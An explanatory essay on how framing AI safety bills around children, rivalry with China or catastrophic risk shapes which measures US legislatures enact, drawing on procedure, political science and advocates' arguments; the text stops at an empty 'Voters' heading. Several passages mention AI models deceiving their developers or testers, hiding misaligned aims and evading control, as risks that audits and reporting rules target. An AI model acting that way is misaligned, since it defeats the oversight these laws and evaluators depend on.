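# How the framing of a bill decides which AI safety measures get enacted

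## How a bill's framing can change what the law contains

AI safety legislation is meant to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether to one user or to a whole population. Three ways of framing these bills are common in the United States. Under a child-safety frame, sponsors present the bill as protection for people under 18. Under a competition frame, they present it as a way to stay ahead of, or safe from, a rival country, today usually China. Under a catastrophic-risk frame, they present it as a way to prevent mass casualties, very large damage or loss of control over AI. The choice of frame may affect what the law contains, because the stated problem tends to determine whom the bill covers, which legislators handle it and who opposes it.

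Imagine three bills in the US House of Representatives that all require the same independent audit. Once a year, a company that builds an AI system must let an outside auditor examine it and must publish a summary of the findings.

In a bill about children, the audit would probably apply to chatbots and apps that minors use. The auditor would look for sexual content, encouragement of self-harm, and features that keep a 13-year-old talking late at night. The bill would naturally go to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles consumer protection. App makers would object, and so might civil-liberties groups worried about speech and age checks, but hardly anyone would object to the bill's aim.

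In a bill about China, the audit becomes more like a security inspection. It would cover models and data centers of strategic value, and the auditor would check whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model. The bill might go to the Armed Services or Foreign Affairs committee. Developers could easily argue that an audit slows down the companies that are supposed to outcompete China.

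In a bill about catastrophe, the audit would cover a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Statutes usually identify them by computing power and revenue. The auditor would test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon and look for misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend, including by deceiving them. No House committee has obvious jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risk. These companies would oppose the bill, along with people who think the danger is speculative.

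All three bills contain the same requirement, but only an auditor working under the bill framed around catastrophe has a reason to check whether a model deceives its developers. An auditor working under the bill framed around China might well inspect the same unreleased model, but to see how well the company guards it.

### Frames, provisions and motives

A frame is the problem that sponsors present a bill as solving and the people they present it as protecting. It shows in the bill's title, its findings (the opening clauses that set out why the law is needed), its scope and its sponsors' speeches. Political scientists use the word similarly. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) describes an issue frame as simplifying a many-sided issue, stressing some elements and leaving out others to push people's reasoning in a preferred direction.

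A bill's provisions set out who must do what, and what happens if they don't. Its scope can be part of both the frame and the provisions. For example, a clause limiting a required audit to products that minors use expresses the frame and is also binding law. So a frame affects a law's content partly by definition. It is an open question whether the frame also affects how likely the audit is to pass, and how strong it is if it does.

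A bill's frame may not reflect its sponsor's motives. A senator worried about losing control of AI may sponsor a child-safety bill because it looks easier to pass. Unlike the frame, which is on the public record, motives are hard to observe. They also make the effect of framing hard to measure, because sponsors often choose a frame to suit the provisions they already want. If child-safety bills rarely contain some measure, the frame may not be the reason, since perhaps nobody who wanted the measure wrote that kind of bill.

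Schiff compared about 4.9 million Twitter messages on AI from the public with 1,477 from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. Members used an ethics frame in 413 messages, an economic-innovation frame in 417 and a competition frame in 187. When the public paid more attention to AI, members later did too, but the effect appeared only for AI in general and for its economic side, not for ethics. These results concern attention on Twitter and may not carry over to legislation. They also predate most of the debate on catastrophic risk, and Schiff notes that an "AI safety" frame gained popularity only more recently.

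### The stages a US bill has to survive

After a member introduces a bill, it normally goes to a committee with authority over its subject, and most bills go no further. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and the chair largely decides which ones get a hearing or a vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025).

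Most bills that reach the House floor are considered under a fast-track procedure called suspension of the rules. It allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, and a bill needs two thirds of those voting to pass. This suits a bill that few members want to be seen opposing, but sponsors must first remove anything that would lead more than a third of voting members to reject it. Most other bills are considered under terms that the Rules Committee proposes, usually in agreement with the majority party's leaders, and can pass by a simple majority.

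The Senate is slower because ending debate on a bill usually takes three fifths of the chamber, and the common shortcut, unanimous consent, fails if a single senator objects. The two chambers must then agree on identical text, so each has a chance to strip out what the other added. The president can veto the result. Congress can override a veto with two thirds of each chamber but rarely manages it, so negotiators usually have to accommodate the president's position before the bill passes.

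Members of Congress try to get around much of this by attaching measures to must-pass bills, which Congress passes every year or cannot let fail, such as the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). They can more easily justify adding a provision about Chinese access to chips to a defense bill than one about chatbots and teenagers.

Congress can remove safety measures as well as add them, because a federal law can override state laws on the same subject. This is called preemption. Preemption bills often include carve-outs, which are categories of state law that the bill leaves in place. A state law's framing can therefore matter years after enactment, if it affects whether the law falls into a category that Congress preserves or one that it overrides.

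### How a frame could reach the text

A bill's framing first affects which committee receives it, because committee boundaries depend on which aspect of a subject the bill addresses. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* uses roads as an example. Transportation and Infrastructure handles road construction, and Appropriations handles the annual funding. Car safety counts as consumer protection, so it belongs to Energy and Commerce.

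Drafters use this to steer bills toward the committees they prefer. *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes* (Oleszek, 2007) describes how sponsors and their staff may meet privately with the House parliamentarian, the nonpartisan official who in practice decides referrals. Members who want a telecommunications bill to go to the Judiciary Committee can write it as an amendment to the Sherman Antitrust Act, and those who want an internet bill to go to Energy and Commerce can amend the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Eminent domain, the seizure of private property for public use, is normally Judiciary's business, but in 2005 the Agriculture Committee received a bill on it because of how the bill defined "federal economic development program".

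In each of those cases, the operative text determined the outcome. The House refers bills according to their provisions, so stirring findings about children won't by themselves change which committee receives a bill. The Senate almost always refers a bill to the one committee whose subject predominates in it, which probably gives framing more influence there.

These decisions last. A former staff director told King (1994), "If you lose with the parliamentarians, you've lost forever." King's *The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions* traces how the House Commerce Committee, now Energy and Commerce, expanded its jurisdiction. Its authority over health policy grew out of shipping, starting with quarantine rules at seaports and then hospitals along the rivers where steamboat boilers kept exploding. In 1956 it gained automobile safety through interstate transportation, so it already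 had jurisdiction when Ralph Nader made car safety a national cause a decade later. Between 1947 and 1990 the committee gained 133 new issues through referrals, 110 of them in connection with bills on subjects it already controlled.

King found that committees fight hardest over new subjects, and AI is one, so the first few referrals could matter a good deal. But since 1975 the House has been able to send one bill to several committees, each working on its own part. King also measured which issues a committee held hearings on, which does not show that a different committee would have written a different law. And committees with broad jurisdictions may take up a new technology however it is framed. *Structure and Opportunity* (Sheingate 2006) found that these committees were the more active ones on biotechnology over 30 years.

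A frame also affects who feels entitled to oppose a bill. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for what became a standard book on agenda-setting, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) argue that every policy has competing images and that public attention tends to settle on one at a time. In 1955 Americans expected nuclear power to be "too cheap to meter", but two decades later they thought it was dangerous and somehow devious. When the image changes, policy often changes too. Different venues, such as a committee or a state government, can favor different images at the same time, so a group that loses in one can try another.

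Baumgartner and Jones devote a chapter, "Politics without Opponents", to drug abuse and child abuse, which have no politically legitimate defenders. A child-safety frame is attractive for the same reason. But Baumgartner and Jones add that policy on these subjects can still range from education and treatment to criminal punishment. Agreeing that something is bad doesn't settle what to do about it. No AI company will defend harm to children, but it can argue that an audit threatens users' privacy or that a key definition is too vague to comply with. The dispute then moves to the details of the text, which fewer people follow. The Kids Online Safety Act, which senators first introduced in 2022, is the obvious test case.

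Opponents of a bill on catastrophic risk can attack its premise, which is an old difficulty in regulation. *Social Construction of Target Populations* (Schneider and Ingram, 1993) sets out an influential theory of how a group's popular image, or "social construction," shapes policy. A target population is a group whose behavior or welfare a policy affects. When legislators try to regulate a well-regarded business, Schneider and Ingram observe, the business fights hard and argues that the rule won't produce the promised result. The people who would eventually benefit give less support than one might expect, because they aren't sure the rule would work either. The paper isn't about AI, but the problem is especially severe for a catastrophic-risk bill, because the beneficiaries are everybody and the harm hasn't happened.

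Framing probably affects the content of a law most directly through the bill's definitions. Schneider and Ingram write that policy "creates the boundaries of target populations" by specifying who is eligible. The problem a bill is meant to solve suggests where those boundaries should go. A child-safety bill may cover hundreds of companies, including small ones, but only for harms to minors. A catastrophic-risk bill may cover five or ten companies, but it can apply to conduct that has not yet injured anyone. If a model deceives its evaluators during a test inside the company, with no child using it and no foreign government involved, a child-safety or competition bill may not cover the event.

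Policy tools are the means a law uses to get people to act, such as subsidies, advice, mandates and penalties. Schneider and Ingram sort groups by political power and public image, and predict that laws will use different tools for each combination.

| Group | Their examples | Treatment they predict |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged: powerful, well regarded | Business, veterans, scientists | Benefits, free information and technical help; self-regulation when a burden is unavoidable |
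| Contenders: powerful, poorly regarded | The rich, big unions | Visible burdens with little real effect; complex, vague statutes that leave much to agencies |
| Dependents: weak, well regarded | Children, mothers | Symbolic gestures, information, and rules made on their behalf; little money |
| Deviants: weak, poorly regarded | Criminals, drug addicts | Sanctions and force |

An AI bill has at least two target populations, the people it protects and the companies it burdens, and the frame can change how the companies are seen. Under a competition frame, American developers look like national assets, and the theory predicts voluntary testing and government help rather than mandates. Schneider and Ingram noted that national defense and economic competitiveness already served to justify more than $75 billion a year in federal science and technology money for large corporations and universities.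 The 2024 law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the US market suggests that a rival country's firms don't get the same favorable treatment. Under a child-safety frame, the same American developers look more like contenders, rich and distrusted, and the theory predicts burdens that sound heavier than they are. A catastrophic-risk frame is harder to classify because the protected group is everyone alive, presumably one of the groups the theory allows to have no settled image.

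The table is theory, and Schneider and Ingram conceded in 1993 that their placements were guesses because nobody had studied how elected officials see these groups. Lieberman, in *Social Construction (Continued)*, called the account "circular". That is a real danger, because if lenient treatment is the evidence that a group is well regarded, then its good image can't also explain the lenient treatment. Schneider and Ingram replied that they wanted to understand how images shape policy, which then shapes how citizens see things and take part in politics. Such a loop is possible, but showing it requires measuring a group's image independently of how policy treats it. Pierce, Siddiki and colleagues, in *Social Construction and Policy Design*, counted 111 empirical applications of the theory up to 2013. Yet when Kreitzer and Smith (2018) set out to check the four categories in *Reproducible and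 Replicable*, they found that no one had systematically sorted politically important groups into them. Young people don't fit neatly into one category either, and *Social Constructions of Children and Youth* applies all four to them.

A bill's framing can also affect whether the law survives in court. Under the First Amendment, a law that restricts speech because of its content generally faces strict scrutiny, so the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Rules that burden speech only incidentally face the easier test of intermediate scrutiny, and ordinary economic regulation needs only a rational basis. Judges look at what a law does rather than its title, but a child-safety frame leads drafters to regulate content, since sponsors usually want to keep certain material away from minors. To the extent that courts treat a chatbot's output as speech,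 an audit for harmful content is more open to a First Amendment challenge than a security audit. Courts tend to give national-security aims some deference, as the Supreme Court did when it upheld the TikTok law in January 2025. A catastrophic-risk law mostly regulates engineering, though a duty to publish safety plans raises the question of when the government may compel a company to speak.

### Eight safety measures

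Eight measures make up most of what AI safety advocates ask legislatures for, and any of them could in principle appear under any of the three frames.

- Published safety frameworks: a developer must write, publish and follow a plan for managing severe risks.
- Incident reporting: a developer must tell a government body when something goes seriously wrong.
- Whistleblower protection: employers may not punish staff who report dangers.
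- Independent audits: outsiders check a developer's systems and practices against the law or the developer's own commitments.
- Liability or a duty of care: a developer must pay for harm it causes, or take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms. Some versions add a private right of action, which lets injured people sue as well as the government.
- Government power to correct or block a model: an agency can order changes to a model or stop its release.
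- Chip and computing controls: the government limits who may buy, import or rent the hardware that advanced AI needs.
- Government testing and security standards for developers: officials evaluate models, and developers must guard them against theft and sabotage.

These measures differ greatly in how much they address misalignment. Early evidence that a model is pursuing its own aims will probably appear inside the company that trained it, perhaps before release, and the model may be hiding it. Frameworks, incident reports, whistleblowers, audits and government tests can all reveal such evidence to people outside the company, and the power to correct or block a model lets someone act on it. Liability helps less, because although it gives developers a reason to be careful, a lawsuit generally requires an injury that has already happened. Chip controls affect who can train a powerful model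 and how soon, and security standards mostly address theft; neither does much to establish whether a model does what its developers intended. Even the most relevant measures depend on their definitions. For example, a reporting rule that defines an incident as harm to a minor would not require a company to report that a model lied to its testers.

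## Four views on how AI safety measures get enacted

People who want AI safety measures enacted disagree about how to present them. Some would start with children, because the victims are real and both parties want to protect them. Others would start with China, because Congress passes security legislation every year, even when it neglects other issues. A smaller group thinks advocates should tell lawmakers directly that AI could kill everyone. Some observers doubt that presentation matters much and expect money, party control and the legislative calendar to decide most outcomes. Few people hold only one of these views. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has drafted a bill that combines concerns about child safety, national rivalry and loss of control over AI.

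### Start with children

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 alongside parents who blamed chatbots for their children's suicides or self-harm. The bill would ban AI companions for minors, require companions to disclose that they aren't human, and make it a crime for companies to knowingly offer minors companions that solicit or produce sexual content. In his office's press release, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), Hawley said Congress has "a moral duty to enact bright-line rules." Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who wrote the bill with him, said technology companies had put profit ahead of children too often to be trusted to police themselves.

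Sponsors know that an industry lobbyist can dispute a forecast about superintelligence much more easily than what happened to a child whose parents are in the room. Hawley's office noted in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that parents watched the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approve the bill in April 2026. Blackburn had just joined a rally of bereaved parents outside the Capitol when she argued for her own, much broader bill in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*. She wrote that it would "first and foremost" protect children through a duty of care.

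The lawsuits also suggest what sort of law to write. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's moderation system had flagged more than 300 of his messages as self-harm content, but according to the complaint it never stopped a conversation and nobody alerted his parents. *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* (Burtell and Thayer, 2026), a proposal from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, would make companies report publicly every quarter what risks to minors they have identified, what safeguards they use, and how well those safeguards work. If "minors" were changed to "the public", this would be fairly close to a published safety framework. The proposal would also protect employees who report "unsafe practices", a phrase that doesn't mention children.

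Other child-safety texts contain more of the eight measures. *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a summary from the Office of Senator Curtis, lists annual independent audits of chatbot providers and an incident reporting system. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from Senator Blackburn's office, places her duty of care under the heading "Protecting Children" but describes it as a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users, with no age limit.

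Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, openly advocates starting with child safety laws and using them as a precedent for broader AI regulation. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, available on openparliament.ca, he called child safety "so incredibly politically salient and winnable right now" and put support among American Republicans and Democrats at about 95%. Under his plan, lawmakers would first require companies to show independent experts that a product's benefits outweigh its harms, including any increase in children's suicide risk. They could then add standards for models that might teach terrorists to make bioweapons or that could overthrow the government.

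Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, compares AI models to car seats, which manufacturers have to test before selling. In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, he says the focus on kids "caused safety to become a conversation in AI", where previously people talked only about beating China. Some AI safety communicators reach a similar conclusion from public opinion research. In *From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations reports that messages about jobs and children moved people most in tests, while messages about extinction moved them least. It therefore expects everyday worries to create "policy demand" for structural rules.

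The later widening is the uncertain part of the plan, since companies may prefer to stop at the narrow version. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI politics, warned in *AI & Child Safety* that age gates have failed on every platform forced to adopt them, but let developers blame the child or the parents when something goes wrong. He would rather use the public's attention to debate the way persuasive chatbots should treat users of any age. "Whack-a-mole solutions," he wrote, "gradually strip political salience from important issues." Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, described the reverse of Tegmark's plan. He told Transformer that ideally Congress would require audits of frontier companies' safety practices in general and treat risks to children within that system.

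### Start with national competition

Congress has far more experience legislating against foreign rivals than regulating future AI systems. The committees that write defense and trade law already deal with chip exports, stolen secrets and weapons testing, and they have a bill that passes every year. They can add chip controls, government testing of AI and rules against model theft with hardly any adaptation. A legislator who believes that China wants to steal AI can vote for all of these measures without also believing that AI might escape human control.

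A testing program built for security could also find problems unrelated to China. Once government scientists have access to unreleased models and the staff to study them, checking for deception takes fairly little extra work. Senator Blackburn's draft bill shows how this might happen. Her office promotes it as a way to ensure that America "triumphs over foreign adversaries in the global race for AI dominance", but it is also one of the few bills to address misalignment and foreign attack so closely together. It would set up a Department of Energy program to evaluate advanced AI systems and collect data on "loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries".

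Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, endorsed the draft in similar terms. He said in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* that if America wants to lead, it needs "rules of the road that build public trust in adopting AI". By this argument, safety rules help the country compete because people and businesses won't adopt technology they distrust.

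The same appeal works at least as well for opponents of regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, has said that regulation would "set the U.S. behind China in the race to lead AI innovation". Vice President JD Vance told the 2025 AI summit in Paris that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry". In comments to the White House that year, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition". In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Slowing rivals is an argument for chip controls, but accelerating innovation is an argument against most of the other measures.

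Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, has made the most sustained case against this reasoning. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any oversight could. He takes the security goal as given and asks whether deregulation serves it. Three things would have to be true:

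- A lead gained through deregulation would have to last. Abiri doubts it, because the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months.
- Regulation would have to slow companies down substantially. He argues that clear rules often help, by reducing uncertainty and attracting investment.
- Moving faster without safeguards would have to make the country safer overall. He expects the reverse. Deregulation would bring more cyberattacks and automated disinformation in the near term, then wider access to bioweapons, and eventually artificial general intelligence (AGI) that nobody can control.

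Each country's sprint also gives its rival a reason to sprint, so both end up less secure. This is why the paper's title echoes nuclear strategy.

The second step looks weakest to me, since Abiri notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Rapid diffusion also complicates his conclusion, because if Chinese developers are only months behind, American safeguards alone won't keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation for long. The argument is still useful to anyone drafting a safety bill about China, because it is a national security argument that opposes the inference from rivalry to deregulation.

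Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, go further and object to racing itself, because the United States might lose, the race might start a war, and either side might lose control of what it builds. If they are right, framing a bill around competition has a downside even when its provisions are good, because it strengthens the case for hurrying. They cite a congressional commission that recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Vance was more hesitant when an interviewer asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, and asked in turn, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?"

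### Name the catastrophe

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thinks advocates have been too timid. His main example, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, is SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risk that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had urged friends drafting the bill to say much more explicitly that AI could cause extinction, and to ask for strong, enforceable regulation. He describes the version that passed the legislature as more or less requiring annual safety reports.

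One of the drafters concluded from the veto that a slightly weaker bill might have become law, while Soares thought the message had failed. Politicians such as Cruz and Vance were talking about regulation as a burden on "a normal budding technology industry", apparently unaware that lives were at stake. Soares thinks they had some excuse. He wrote that "people can often tell when you're being fishy", and the sponsors were asking for paperwork, which seemed inconsistent with really believing that everyone might die.

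He also tells of a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was a respectable security threat, that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied by describing much bigger worries, including superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map". A legislator who acts on respectable concerns like the guests' will write a law about Iran, or about teenagers, and has little reason to ask whether a model deceives the people testing it.

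ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has tried being candid on a larger scale in Britain. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2026) describes asking parliamentarians to support a statement whose first sentence mentions "the risk of extinction from AI". Staffers and members of Parliament warned her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026, and *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), an outside assessment, later counted 125. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and signatures came faster.

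García Martínez found that a lawmaker's party made little difference to how a meeting went. She gives everyone the same message, because a campaigner who tailors it will eventually be caught and lose the trust of both sides. "Don't make arguments others can't repeat," she advises. She is more flexible about policy design and would give up details to protect whatever makes the law work. Soares would probably accept such compromises too, as long as the sponsors were honest about the danger.

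Some state legislators name the danger in their bills but ask for less than Soares would like. Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047 as a California state senator, followed it with SB 53, which defines "catastrophic risk" and counts a model evading its developer's control as one source of it. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote mass casualties and billion-dollar damage into the RAISE Act. This makes the frame part of the law, so companies have to report on the danger the sponsors had in mind. But by Soares's standard, a legislator might still find it odd that the duties are mostly to write plans, follow them and report incidents.

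The evidence that candor works is encouraging but thin. Soares concedes that the fate of SB 1047 fits his drafter friend's theory as well as his own. He puts more weight on the reception of his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Five of the seven national security professionals they approached for endorsements praised it strongly, but most elected officials declined to comment, and some praised it only in private. ControlAI's signatures are stronger evidence because they are public, but a backbencher risks much less by signing a statement than by voting for a law that the government and the industry oppose. The statement also goes beyond extinction to say that superintelligence would compromise national security, and *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* describes the signatories as recognizing a national security threat.

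### Framing decides little

Skeptics hold that lawmakers respond mainly to donors, party leaders and organized groups, and much less to the wording of a bill's title. The subtitle of Leicht's *Seductive Salience* sums up this view as "AI politics will be about politics, not AI." In a well-known general version of the argument, political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared nearly 1,800 policy questions and found in 2014 that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on US policy, while those of business groups and the wealthy had a substantial effect. If that is right, a frame that wins over the public may change very little in Congress.

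Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to a count that García Martínez quotes, though many presumably worked on other subjects. Technology investors and companies have since committed up to $200 million to two super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. One, Leading the Future, began with $100 million from backers including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

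In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht imagines how such a group might use its $100 million without spending much of it. The group calls a congressional office, mentions the money and what a crypto super PAC did to its opponents, and lists the AI safety organizations it hopes the office isn't talking to. Few voters have strong feelings about frontier AI safety, so most offices would stop talking to those organizations. It would be harder to scare offices away from child-safety organizations or labor unions, because voters care about child safety and labor issues.

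Suppose a popular child-safety bill also contains a few provisions on frontier models. Lobbyists may be unable to stop the bill, but Leicht expects them to "pick off single clauses that are not as politically vital". If removing a frontier clause would win industry's support late in the process, he sees little reason to think the children's groups would risk their own bill to keep it. They might even start meeting without the AI safety groups to attract less hostile attention.

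Procedure can matter as much as money. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill that was mostly about taxes and spending. They chose that bill mainly because it was already moving through Congress. Party control also limits what is possible. Leicht doubts that Democratic gains in the 2026 midterm elections would produce a frontier safety law, since a partisan bill is unlikely to pass the Senate. He proposes a trade in which Congress would override some state AI laws, as developers want, and enact narrow but strong federal rules on frontier models. The two sides would settle the terms quietly, before the public was paying much attention, so the bill's public image would have little to do with its contents.

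Companies can also adopt a popular frame and then bargain over the text. In January 2026, OpenAI joined Common Sense Media in backing a California ballot measure on children's AI safety, as KQED reported in *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. You therefore can't tell whether the industry dislikes a measure just from knowing that it is about children.

However, organized money isn't all on one side. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Pro-Family Coalition Launches to Shield Children from AI Dangers*, family groups including the Heritage Foundation planned to spend at least eight figures in 2026 on laws protecting minors from AI. These groups came together because they care about children, and they would not have done so for a bill about model deception. Leicht's argument also depends on voters caring more about some problems than others, which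 is roughly what advocates of a child-safety frame believe. The skeptical view therefore has a strict version, in which framing has no effect on what gets enacted, and Leicht's milder version, in which the frame protects the popular parts of a bill but not the rest.

### Where the views disagree

The views differ on four questions that legislative history can help answer. Their proponents state some of the predictions below explicitly, and the others follow from their reasoning.

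| Question | Start with children | Start with competition | Name the catastrophe | Framing decides little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does framing move votes? | Yes, in both parties, because opposing victims is costly | Yes, among legislators who worry about China, but for and against regulation | Yes, when advocates are frank and ask for enough | Rarely, once party and lobbying are taken into account |
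| What does each frame carry and drop? | Carries audits, incident reports and a duty of care, which lawmakers can widen later | Carries chip controls, security standards and testing; drops liability and most public disclosure | Carries rules aimed at misalignment, which borrowed frames drop | Any frame carries what organized interests accept and drops what they oppose |
| Does one frame's success displace other measures? | No, the first law sets a precedent | Not much, since defense bills have room for additions | Yes, lawmakers feel they have dealt with AI | Only through bargaining, with unpopular clauses going first |
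| Can catastrophic-risk bills pass under their own name? | Eventually, after easier wins | Mostly if recast as security bills | Yes | Yes, where developers can live with the text and the votes are there |

Unanimous committee support for the GUARD Act doesn't show whether framing changes votes, because senators may have supported the bill's ban on AI companions for minors however it was framed. A fairer test would keep the provision the same, vary the stated reason for it, and measure the effects on legislators and the public separately. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a study of political narratives about automation in several countries, found that such narratives shifted people's policy preferences but made them less likely to take political action. If the same is true of AI safety, a frame could increase public support for a measure without putting pressure on members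 of Congress.

The final text of a law is the important evidence of which measures each frame gets enacted, because almost any measure can appear in a draft or a press release, as Blackburn's bill shows. People who would start with children need cases where a duty began with minors and later covered everyone, or was worded broadly from the beginning. Those who would start with competition need a security program that studies misalignment as well as theft. If frontier clauses keep being dropped before enactment, that would favor both Soares and Leicht. Soares would blame sponsors who never told anyone why the clauses mattered, and Leicht would blame the lack of anyone powerful enough to defend them.

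Displacement is harder to establish, because it requires knowing what would otherwise have passed. The White House framework for federal AI legislation, released in March 2026, covered child safety and data centers but left out biological risk and loss of control, as Transformer noted in *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again*. This looks like crowding out, although the White House might have ignored loss of control even without a section on children. Better evidence would be a negotiation in which somebody gave up one measure to get another. Leicht expects such trades to go badly for AI safety groups that rely on their allies. He writes in *The Flood* that child-safety groups and unions "would never go for a deal that traded away preemption for narrow AI safety".

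California's SB 53 shows that a bill openly presented as addressing catastrophic risk can pass in at least one state. Tegmark could answer that Congress is a much harder place to start. Leicht can also account for the law, since he says that opponents of regulation "ultimately shrugged and accepted" it, presumably because it required little they weren't prepared to do. So the strength of such laws matters more here than their number. If a law let officials block a dangerous model and passed despite determined opposition from developers, it would be good evidence for Soares's view and rather hard for the skeptics to explain.

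## What experiments show about framing, legislators and voters

Researchers have tested messages about AI on state legislators, survey panels and focus groups. Most of these studies varied the reason given for worrying about AI. Very few varied the reason given for a particular rule, though a sponsor choosing between a child-safety bill and a China bill would want that comparison. The results are therefore better evidence of how framing affects attention and opinion than of which clauses stay in a bill.

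### Legislators

In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, worked with a nonpartisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. They sent each legislator one of six versions, chosen at random. Some versions told a story, such as the growing rivalry with China or the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others offered neutral expert information and a fact sheet. A control version gave only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar on AI.

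Schiff and Schiff counted it as engagement when someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended the webinar. Stories raised engagement by 30 percent over the control email, and expert information did about as well. In both parties, emails about AI's social and ethical effects did as well as those about its economic and geopolitical effects.

A click is a weak sign of support. It takes almost no effort, a staff member may have made it, and a legislator who dislikes regulation has as much reason to read about AI as one who wants more regulation. The emails didn't ask anyone to back a rule, and the experiment didn't include a lobbyist making the opposite case. The 30 percent is also a relative increase, so if ten offices in a hundred would have clicked anyway, it means three more clicked.

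The experiment found no difference between the frames, although people often assume that legislators mainly want to hear about innovation and growth. But the economic emails covered both innovation and rivalry with China, and the ethical ones covered harms like wrongful arrest. The experiment didn't compare child safety with catastrophe, or either of them with competition alone.

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist then at the University of Chicago, ran an experiment that came closer to real decisions. In 2015 he worked as an unpaid intern for a veterans' caucus in a Southern state legislature and briefed about 75 legislators on pending bills. He randomly chose four of 16 bills for each legislator, so he could compare support for a bill between legislators who had been briefed on it and those who hadn't. In the podcast episode *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (Grossmann 2022), he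 said that talking to 20 legislators persuaded about one of them to cosponsor a bill, which means publicly adding their name to it. He repeated the experiment in 2016. Pooling the two years, he found that briefing a legislator also influenced their officemate, by about 60 percent as much.

Cosponsorship is public, so it is better evidence than a click. However, Zelizer varied how much legislators knew about a bill, not how he presented it. He also expects much less spillover on contested issues, where legislators already know a lot. Even a bill with a good image can fail. In one of his examples, a bill would have let students training to be military officers collect a state scholarship for longer. It was pro-military, pro-student and pro-education, but it died because it cost money.

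Grossmann also interviewed Christian Fong, who studied members of Congress joining a committee partway through a term. After a member joined, colleagues who usually cosponsored that member's bills voted with the member about four more times over the session. If framing influences which committee gets a bill, it may also influence whose advice other members follow on it.

In the Twitter data that Schiff collected, 28 percent of messages about AI from members of Congress used an ethics frame, compared with about 5 percent of the public's. Public attention to ethics didn't predict attention to it in Congress, although Schiff cautions that his methods give only suggestive evidence about causes. Together with the email experiment, this suggests that legislators will listen to an ethical argument when someone brings it to them, but don't pick it up from public discussion.

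The same researchers have also looked at how AI bills become partisan. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislative offices and studied AI regulation that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois enacted between 2019 and 2022. They identify four things that can set the parties against each other:

- how a bill defines the problem
- which policy tools it uses
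- who takes part in the debate
- which existing policy area the bill lands in, such as criminal justice or insurance

The parties often cooperated in those years. Neither owned the issue yet, legislators deferred to academics and other nonpartisan experts, and advocates could steer a bill toward a policy area where the parties weren't already fighting, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". Cooperation became harder as AI became tied to subjects that one party already owned, lobbyists coordinated better, and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones.

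The survey evidence is limited because only about 2 percent of the offices responded, and Republicans were slightly overrepresented. The case studies cover only enacted laws, so they can't show how often the same tactics failed. Still, a popular frame may not protect a strong provision, because legislators who agree on the problem can split along party lines once a bill moves from studying it to imposing liability.

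### Voters

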